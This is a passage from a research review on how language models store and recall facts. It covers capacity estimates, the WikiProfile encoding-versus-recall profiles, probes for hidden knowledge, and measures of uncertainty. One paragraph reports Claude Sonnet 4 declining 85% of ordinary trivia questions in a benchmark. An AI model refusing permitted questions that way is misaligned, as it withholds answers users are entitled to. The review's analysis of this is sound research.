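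How a passage refers to an entity also seems to matter. In the LMEnt data, frequent facts that the model answered correctly had a slightly higher share of passages that named both entities rather than using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing the indirect mentions with names to test whether it is causal.

Seeing a fact in training under one name for a person or thing may not help a model answer a question that uses another name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia's redirect pages to ask 13 models about the same facts under different names. Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also named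 a footballer's sport correctly when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II, but not when it used his full name, José García Castro. Spelling variants changed the outcome less often than aliases and abbreviations did.

For models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues separated how often an entity appears under all its names from how often the name used in the question appears. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities go together after removing what a third explains. For Wikipedia's standard names, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the entity's frequency and -0.009 with the name's own frequency. For alternative names, the partial correlations were 0.146 and 0.064. Mentions under one name therefore seem to help with questions that use another, but all of these correlations are weak. If a model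 is right under one name and wrong under another, its weights probably hold the fact. Some researchers argue that models often store rare facts but fail to recall them.

A famous entity can have facts that few texts state, such as the year a well-known bridge opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared how often models could name places and institutions with how often they could say when these were founded or opened. For obscure entities, with Wikipedia pages in five languages or fewer, the success rates were 30% for names and 26% for years. For prominent ones, with pages in 16 or more languages, they were 73% and 47%. Li concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the training text states that specific fact under the right name. However, Li did not measure this frequency directly, and the group of prominent entities contains only 39 questions.

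A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact, by choosing the name it has seen more often. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. Early in training, the study's small models tended to choose the country that the training text mentioned more often. This habit often gives the right answer because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), but it fails for France and Brazil because France is mentioned more. When Chan and colleagues evened out the number of mentions, the habit became much weaker, which shows that the uneven counts had caused it. The same early phase appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A study that relates counts to accuracy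 may therefore overestimate a model's knowledge when the model has only learned which names are common.

### Exposures and wording

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the first of several papers on factual knowledge under that title, introduced biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gives a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The place of work depends on the employer, but the other values are random and independent. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses these biographies because the experimenter controls how often each fact appears, and because no fact in them follows from another, so a right answer must come from recall rather than reasoning.

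Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used such biographies to measure how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A fact with two equally likely values carries one bit, and one with 1,024 carries 10. The birth dates in their data have 67,200 possible values, so each carries about 16 bits. Adding the birthplace, university, field and employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person. The place of work adds nothing because the employer determines it.

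Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million people. They calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored from how accurately it predicted the details. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of different sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, across different kinds of biography. After 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. An exposure is one statement of the fact, so a single pass through a large collection of text can supply many. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might include 1,000 statements of the capital of the United States.

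Repeating a fact in identical words does much less to make it usable than restating it in different words. Another part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), trained models on biographies of a group of people and on questions about some of them, then tested the models with questions about the rest. When the training text contained one fixed biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When it contained five, with different wording and the sentences in a different order, they answered more than 96.6% correctly.

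The likely reason is that fixed wording gives the model an easier way to predict the text. If a woman's university always follows the same sentence about her birthplace, the model can learn to predict the university from that sentence without linking it to her name. A question that starts from her name then lacks the wording the model relies on. Rewording and reordering remove this shortcut because the name becomes the one thing the different versions share.

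The fixed biographies are hard to classify under any definition of a knowledge gap. A model can learn to reproduce the text, so the information is in its weights, but the model can't use it to answer questions. This would count as an encoding failure. The result also depends on the training procedure. Models trained on biographies and questions mixed together from the start answered over 85% of the test questions, even with a single biography per person.

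### A capacity calculation

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store two billion bits. If each fact takes 10 bits, the model can hold 200 million facts. Ten bits is about enough to specify the year an institution was founded, if that year falls within the past thousand. The other rows in the table use Allen-Zhu and Li's results from less favourable conditions.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | 10-bit facts per billion parameters |
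|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no other text | 2 | 200 million |
| 100 exposures, no other text | 1 | 100 million |
| 1,000 exposures, with seven junk tokens for every useful one | about 0.8 | about 77 million |
| Well-trained model, then rounded to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 70 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven junk tokens for every useful one | about 0.05 | about 5 million |

Junk text does the most damage when useful facts are fairly rare. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times in training, junk text cut its capacity for those facts by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, so that a model could learn on its own which sources to prioritize.

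A real model will hold far fewer than 200 million such facts per billion parameters. Showing it 200 million facts 1,000 times each, at ten tokens per statement, would take two trillion tokens that contained nothing else. In real text, well-known facts appear far more than 1,000 times and most others only a few times. In OLMo-2's training text, for example, Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China but only 6.8 million of Luxembourg, which is still a well-known country. The weights also have to encode grammar, reasoning and the names themselves.

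Models may have room for more facts than this ceiling suggests. Real facts are partly predictable (someone born in Lyon probably speaks French), so they need fewer bits than random ones. Li also cites a later estimate by Morris and others of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the ceiling but would not make up for facts that appear too rarely in the training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could store more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. In practice, models can fall far short of that capacity. Even in the longest training run of the LMEnt models, a fact that appears once in Wikipedia gets six exposures, well below the 100 at which capacity had already halved. There is also a statistical argument that a model of any capacity will tend to make errors on facts that its training text states only once.

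### Larger models and rarer facts

Li's study is the broadest comparison of model size and factual recall, covering open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Its test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask for the founding years of universities, museums or bridges. Others ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

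Li assigned the tiers by putting the questions to six reference models of increasing size. Each question belongs to the tier of the first model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of them answered correctly. The last column below gives the gain in accuracy with a tenfold increase in parameters among the open models.

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
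|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

Small models answer most of the easiest questions, and even the largest open models miss most of the hardest, so size matters most for questions of medium difficulty. Averaged over all difficulty tiers, accuracy rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. In a linear fit to the results of 93 open models, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.910$). These figures cover the 1,311 questions left after Li removed 89 as ambiguous or wrong.

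The way Li selected questions makes this fit look somewhat better than it otherwise would. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Li's stated reason was that such questions are probably ambiguous, but dropping them also removes facts that contradict the pattern under study. Five of the six reference models are also among the 93 models in the fit. Li refitted the line with each model left out in turn and found almost the same $R^2$, which addresses this overlap but not the effect of dropping questions.

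Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of parameters called experts but use only a few of them for each token, allow a more specific test of where facts are stored. Among 41 such models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number active for each token accounted for 41%. This fits with facts being spread across all the experts. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

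Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy at a fixed model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, accuracy rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods seem to have improved reasoning much more than the storage of rare facts.

Li mainly wanted to run the calculation backwards to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. In a 2026 LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers who write as Sturb and LawrenceC criticized the first version of the paper in detail. That version took off a point for each wrong answer, and its code then raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess more often, so this step raised their scores most. Without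 it, $R^2$ fell from 0.917 to 0.815. The critics also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name.

In reply, Li confirmed that this step alone raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 8.8 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and gives ranges instead of single figures. Its 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The critics' own tests confirmed the finding that newer models recall no more than older models of the same size.

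Even in the revised version, a low score does not always indicate missing knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The scoring counts a declined question as a fact the model doesn't know. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the sixth-tier questions directly and 46.4% when it could reason first, so it probably held many of the facts it didn't give at once. Across 30 pairs of models with and without such reasoning, the average gain was only 2.3 points.

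### Rare facts on which sources disagree

Sources often contradict each other about obscure facts, and a model may then store only one version. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions that sources answer differently. They started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, used language models to find pairs that contradicted each other, and had human reviewers check that independent sources supported both versions. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives it as 27 August.

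They put the questions to 32 models without documents or search. In the table, "neither" includes any response that contained a wrong answer.

| Model | Both versions | One version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The larger Qwen model gave at least one version far more often than the smaller one, but most of its answers were still incomplete. An incomplete answer does not prove that the weights lack the other version, because a model may leave out a date that it treats as an error. For example, 27 August was the day of Mother Teresa's baptism, not her birth. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, so the model could produce some of the facts it left out when it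 answered without reasoning.

Pan and colleagues also counted the pages that supported each version. An increase of one standard deviation in pages for the less common version was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. Additional pages for the more common version were associated mainly with fewer failures and more one-sided answers. This suggests that extra pages repeating the more common version do little to help a model recall the less common one.

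The counts, however, come from a public web collection because most developers do not disclose their training text. Developers also tend to repeat sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, so the models' actual exposure may differ greatly from the counts. Pan and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. To test for causation, someone would have to add or remove pages supporting one version and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with TriviaQA.

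## Is a wrong answer a sign of missing knowledge or of failed recall?

A model may fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, even though it can complete a passage about the band's early history with the name of the club. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish this recall failure from an encoding failure, in which the model hasn't stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues devised a way to distinguish the two using only a model's answers. They concluded that the strongest models store nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, and that most of these models' errors are recall failures.

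### Knowledge profiles

Calderon and colleagues take each fact from a Wikipedia passage. They call the first entity to appear the subject and the later one the object. Here the subject is Oasis and the object is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

They test encoding by recreating the conditions of training. In one task, the model receives the passage up to just before the club's name and has to continue it. The other task replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about where Oasis first played, because models trained as chatbots often continue a sentence without stating the fact.

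They test recall with four questions, asked without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the club, and two reverse questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other sounds more like one a user would ask ("Where did Oasis play their first show?").

The model answers every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model marks the answers. If $c$ answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

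$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly six times out of eight, a grade of 0.75. It also scores above 0.5 on three of the questions, but on the fourth it names Oasis only three times out of eight, a grade of 0.375. The model then encodes the fact but does not know it.

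The rules are uneven because one success in a helpful setting is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, whereas a model that knows the fact robustly should still answer correctly when the question's wording or direction changes. The rules also produce more recall failures than an ordinary test would. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%.

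Calderon and colleagues also repeat the four questions with thinking, where the model generates intermediate text before its final answer. They never allow thinking in the passage tasks, because the model could work out an answer it had not stored. The combinations give five profiles, shown here for the Oasis fact.

| Profile | Completes the passage | Passes all four questions directly | Passes all four with thinking |
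|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A model with the last profile might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and new bands often played at it. In the remaining combination, a model answers directly but does not complete the passage. This occurred for fewer than 0.5% of facts, and Calderon and colleagues attribute it to noise.

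### Results for 13 models

WikiProfile, the benchmark built on this method, has 2,150 facts. Calderon and colleagues used it to profile 13 models from Google and OpenAI, five of which appear below. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of failures that involve facts the model did not encode, when the model answers without thinking.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding | Failures on unencoded facts |
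|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 86% |

Missing knowledge usually explains the smallest Gemma's failures on these facts, but rarely explains Gemini 3 Pro's. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but GPT-5.2 encoded only 92.1%, fewer than the older GPT-5.

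Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that larger Gemma 3 models both store more facts and recall more of the facts they store. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. The share of encoded facts that a model recalled directly rose from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. The smallest model had fewer recall failures than the largest (13% against 32%) only because it had encoded so few facts. Calderon and colleagues infer instead that size increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its recall.

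Rarity reduces recall more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap was much larger in recall than in encoding for 10 of the 13 models, all but the three smaller Gemmas. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because the encoding gap can't be large when a model scores about 95% or more on encoding.

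Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" also often fail when a question starts from B, a problem that Berglund and others named the reversal curse. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When given four answer options, no model did clearly worse on the reverse questions, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to produce the answer.

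Some of the multiple-choice questions may be too easy to support this. One asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model could rule out that option without knowing anything about Paterson.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar difference between recognition and recall after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised subject. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer, fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts, so the comparison doesn't show that the model could still recognise the TriviaQA answers it no longer produced.

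Thinking recovers many of the failed answers. In the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For GPT-5, the figures were 64% and 17%. Thinking also narrowed the gaps in recall. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

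Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for these gains. Thinking might vary the answers more, so that a correct one turns up by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. Greater variety would produce correct answers to more questions, but less consistently for each one. The models trained to think instead became more consistent. Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, as expected from greater variety.

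Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues argue that a fact such as the venue of a gig needs no chain of reasoning and that recovery depends strongly on encoding. But they acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it. The recovery rates for unencoded facts also rest on small numbers. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them.

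### Does completing the passage show that a fact is stored?

A strong model might guess the missing name from the passage, which averages about 100 words. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject guessable facts. Its instructions included the example of a passage that opens with the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz, where the missing name is the country on one side of the strait. In a suitable passage, the missing name was that of the horror actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller" (Vincent Price).

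The smallest Gemma received the same passages and passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't make the answer obvious. Larger models guess better, though, because they have more related knowledge to combine with the clues in the passage. Researchers could measure this by giving each model similar passages about events after its training cutoff. Any correct completions would have to be guesses, so researchers could subtract their frequency from the encoding rate.

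Context can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the facts it supplies. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how 31 models respond when a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact they have memorised. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points, and unrelated prose could have much the same effect as a coherent supporting passage. These results may not carry over to WikiProfile, whose passages support the right answer rather than contradict it, but they are a reason to run the encoding test with an unrelated passage of the same length.

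Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's text and more natural ones. But they compared success rates across the whole benchmark. If rewording makes one wrong answer right and one right answer wrong, the rate doesn't change, so recall of individual facts may still depend on wording.

There may also be no single point at which a fact counts as stored. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) identifies separate encodings of the same fact for different tasks in Gemma 2, and disables them to see which tasks the model gets worse at. If models generally store facts this way, the encoding that lets a model complete a passage may be useless for answering a question. An apparent recall failure could then be a failure to encode the fact for that task. The same difficulty arises in *Physics of Language Models*,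 where models could learn to reproduce the fixed biographies but not to answer questions about them.

### Near-saturation and obscure facts

The 98% encoding rate seems to conflict with the finding in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that even the largest open models miss most of the hardest questions, mainly because the two studies tested different kinds of facts. Calderon and colleagues used only the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, and they wanted facts that models had probably stored, so that the test would work for small models as well. Even their rare facts are about subjects with their own Wikipedia page. The hardest questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* were chosen because no reference model could answer them.

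The 98% estimate therefore applies to prominent encyclopedic facts, and the share of encoding failures should rise as facts become more obscure. Some wrong answers to the harder questions will still be recall failures, but reasoning added only a few points on average on those questions, which suggests that most of the missing answers were not easily recoverable.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 appear to be the newest models with published profiles. Profiling another frontier model on WikiProfile costs about $500, and the encoding rates are already too high to rise much. Repeating the test with obscure facts would be more informative than profiling another model.

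### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for stored answers without supplying the source passage. They gave models only the first token of the correct answer and let greedy decoding complete it. They call this first-token cueing, after experiments in which the first sound of a word helps people who feel they know the word but can't produce it. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of search-engine questions.

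The cue is the first token of the correct answer. It reveals the whole answer when that answer is a single token, so the main results cover answers of at least two tokens. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The share was 40% to 50% for all but the three weakest models and did not shrink as model size increased. A random first token lowered accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer prefixes of the answer combined.

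Much of this could still be guesswork. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore ran a control on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They also matched the two tokens on the probability the model had assigned them beforehand. A model that used the first token only as a hint should continue both with equal confidence.

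The models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This is a modest effect. Suppose a model recognises the correct start in a share $s$ of the questions and is otherwise equally likely to favour either token. It then favours the correct one in a share

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

of all questions, and the observed rates imply that $s$ is between 20% and 33%. Partial knowledge might explain even these cases. A model that merely associates the 1900 Olympics with France could continue "P" to "Paris" with confidence but hesitate after "L" between Lyon and London.

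Sok and colleagues also had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without the cue, counting a success if any attempt was correct. The model with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the model with 70 billion, the figures were 62% and 47%. This overlap supports the idea that the cue brings out answers the models can reach without it, although 16 attempts also allow for lucky guesses. Sok and colleagues describe this test as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, but in WikiProfile a fact counts as encoded only if the model completes the passage without reasoning.

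Reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers common. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions directly, without reasoning text. For each training question, the model generated a group of answers, and each answer received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The test questions excluded every fact covered in training, so the models could not learn the test answers from the training questions.

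Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 went from 30% to 46%. Fine-tuning the same model on the correct answers left its accuracy at 29%, so the gain probably did not come only from learning the style of answer the test expects.

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training to see which errors the training repaired. The trained model gave the correct answer about 52% of the time when it had appeared in 9 to 16 of those samples, and about 84% of the time when it had appeared in at least 65. The original models could also reach most of the same answers if given 256 attempts. Training therefore seems mainly to have moved probability towards answers the models could already produce.

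Some of the repaired answers had never appeared in the samples at all. The trained models gave the correct answer to 6% to 13% of these questions. An answer can easily be missing from 128 samples without being absent from the model's distribution. If it has a probability of 1%, the chance that it never appears is

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.28.$$

The trained models may also have become better at guessing, so some of the corrected answers may not come from stored facts. On SimpleQA, a set of harder questions, none of the three models improved by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models rarely producing correct answers, which left the training with little to reward. But the models would also have improved this little if their weights lacked most of the facts.

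Repeated sampling can also miss answers that a model's activations appear to contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

An answer's score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates it, or internal, from a probe of the model's activations. If the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones more often than every external score does, the difference is the model's hidden knowledge.

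One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The six candidate answers include two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, so there are eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, and its probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

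Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not appeared. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best outside score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This share fell to 7.2% when they also required the correct answer to have a generation probability below 1%.

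This is good evidence that knowledge is not necessarily missing when a model never produces the answer, but it is less clear that the model holds the complete fact in each of these cases. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so a probe might respond partly to differences in form. The probe's scores can also be low even when its ranking is perfect. For the Volvo B58, it gave "Volvo Buses" 0.47 and "Volvo" 0.08, so a detector that accepted only scores above 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers.

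Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be knowledge that needs the right context. Someone could test this by running the passage tasks on the questions where Gekhman and colleagues found a correct answer that the model never gave. If the model completes those passages, the two methods are probably detecting the same stored facts.

### Confident errors on facts a model can otherwise answer

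Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models make confident errors even on facts they can recall in another setting. A consistent and confident error therefore does not by itself show that a model has a false belief or a gap. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all of several attempts. They then added a short introduction before each question and kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong. One introduction imitates a child asking for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the model has to answer as Bob.

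They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones in an equal mix. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the cutoff. After the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

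The same confident errors tended to recur under both introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4%, so random noise does not explain the recurrence.

The percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the introductions were designed to cause mistakes. Also, in the story about the students, Alice is smarter than Bob and Bob only needs to pass, so a model might give a wrong answer because it fits the character. But confident errors also appeared with the child's introduction, which contains no such suggestion.

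In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether their labels for known and unknown facts reflect a difference inside the model. They used steering, which alters a model's activations while it generates an answer and should help only if the model has stored the fact. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on facts labelled as known and by less than 8% on facts labelled as unknown. The labels therefore capture a real difference, although we would also expect a smaller effect on the unknown group if it contained some stored facts that six attempts had missed.

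### Detectors trained on right and wrong answers

A detector trained on right and wrong answers learns to predict failure, whatever the cause. A perfect one would flag every WikiProfile fact that GPT-5.2 fails to recall directly, about 43% of the total, even though GPT-5.2 has encoded 82% of those flagged facts. An application that refused to answer whenever the detector raised a flag would lose the correct answers that GPT-5.2 gives with thinking for 44% of the flagged facts.

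AUROC can hide the problem. Suppose the detector gives all flagged facts the same high score and all others the same low score. Each unencoded fact then beats every fact the model recalls (56.6% of the total) and ties with every encoded fact the model fails to recall (35.5%). With ties counted as half, the AUROC for missing knowledge is

$$\frac{56.6 + 35.5/2}{56.6 + 35.5} \approx 0.81.$$

This detector cannot tell an encoding failure from a recall failure, despite its respectable score of 0.81. To test whether a detector can, researchers would need to calculate the AUROC on the wrong answers alone, where this one would score 0.5.

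Detectors trained the same way can also detect different things in different models. On the smallest Gemma, 86% of the failures involve facts the model hasn't encoded, so an error detector mostly detects missing knowledge. On Gemini 3 Pro, it mostly detects recall failures. A method that seems to find knowledge gaps in a small open model may therefore stop finding them in a larger one, even if it predicts errors just as accurately.

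Uncertainty alone does not show whether a model lacks a fact or failed to recall it. Sok and colleagues found that entropy at the first answer token predicted errors in all 16 models, with AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.85. But when the correct token was the model's second to fifth choice, supplying it corrected about two-thirds of the errors. Entropy can therefore be high even when the model almost recalled the fact. Models also make confident errors on facts they have stored, and a detector trained on error labels will learn to treat these errors as missing knowledge.

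Training a detector on whether the model encodes each fact, instead of whether it answers correctly, would bring it closer to detecting missing knowledge. A wrong answer about an encoded fact would then count as present knowledge. WikiProfile has too few unencoded facts to do this for the strongest models, with only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers would need more obscure facts, or models whose training text they control, so that they know which facts the text omits.

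## Does disagreement between answers or between models reveal missing knowledge?

A model that gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads may know that the coin is fair, or it may know that the coin is biased but not which way. The probability is the same in both cases, but only in the second is there more to learn about the coin. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) points out that good calibration does not distinguish the two cases. If a model cannot tell coins that favour heads from an equal number that favour tails, its prediction of 50% is right on average even though it is wrong for each coin.

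Suppose a model gives Lyon and Paris 50% each as the birthplace of a minor French painter who was born in Lyon. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for a fair coin flip, so entropy alone does not show whether more training text would help. Detecting missing knowledge requires further information, which can come from other models or from how one model's answer changes when its prompt changes.

### Mutual information

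The Bayesian remedy is to compare the predictions of many plausible models and measure their disagreement, the epistemic term in the standard entropy formula. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, credit that formula to Depeweg and others (2018). Rearranged to isolate the disagreement, it is

$$I(Y;\theta \mid x) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(Y \mid x,\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(Y \mid x,\theta)\big],$$

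where $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $\theta$ the weights of one model in the set. The table shows both terms and their difference, the mutual information, in nats for the painter's birthplace, with two equally plausible models.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon 90%, Paris 10% | Lyon 10%, Paris 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
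| Lyon 50%, Paris 50% | Lyon 50%, Paris 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Lyon 10%, Paris 90% | Lyon 10%, Paris 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Two models with opposite preferences give a mutual information of about 0.37. Two models that are both completely unsure give zero, which is correct for a fair coin but wrong for the painter. Cases like the painter are probably common, because training rewards a language model for spreading its probability over the plausible answers when it lacks a fact, and several models may learn to spread it in the same way. Two models that are both confident of the same wrong city also give zero. Mutual information therefore reveals a knowledge gap only if the gap makes the models' predictions differ.

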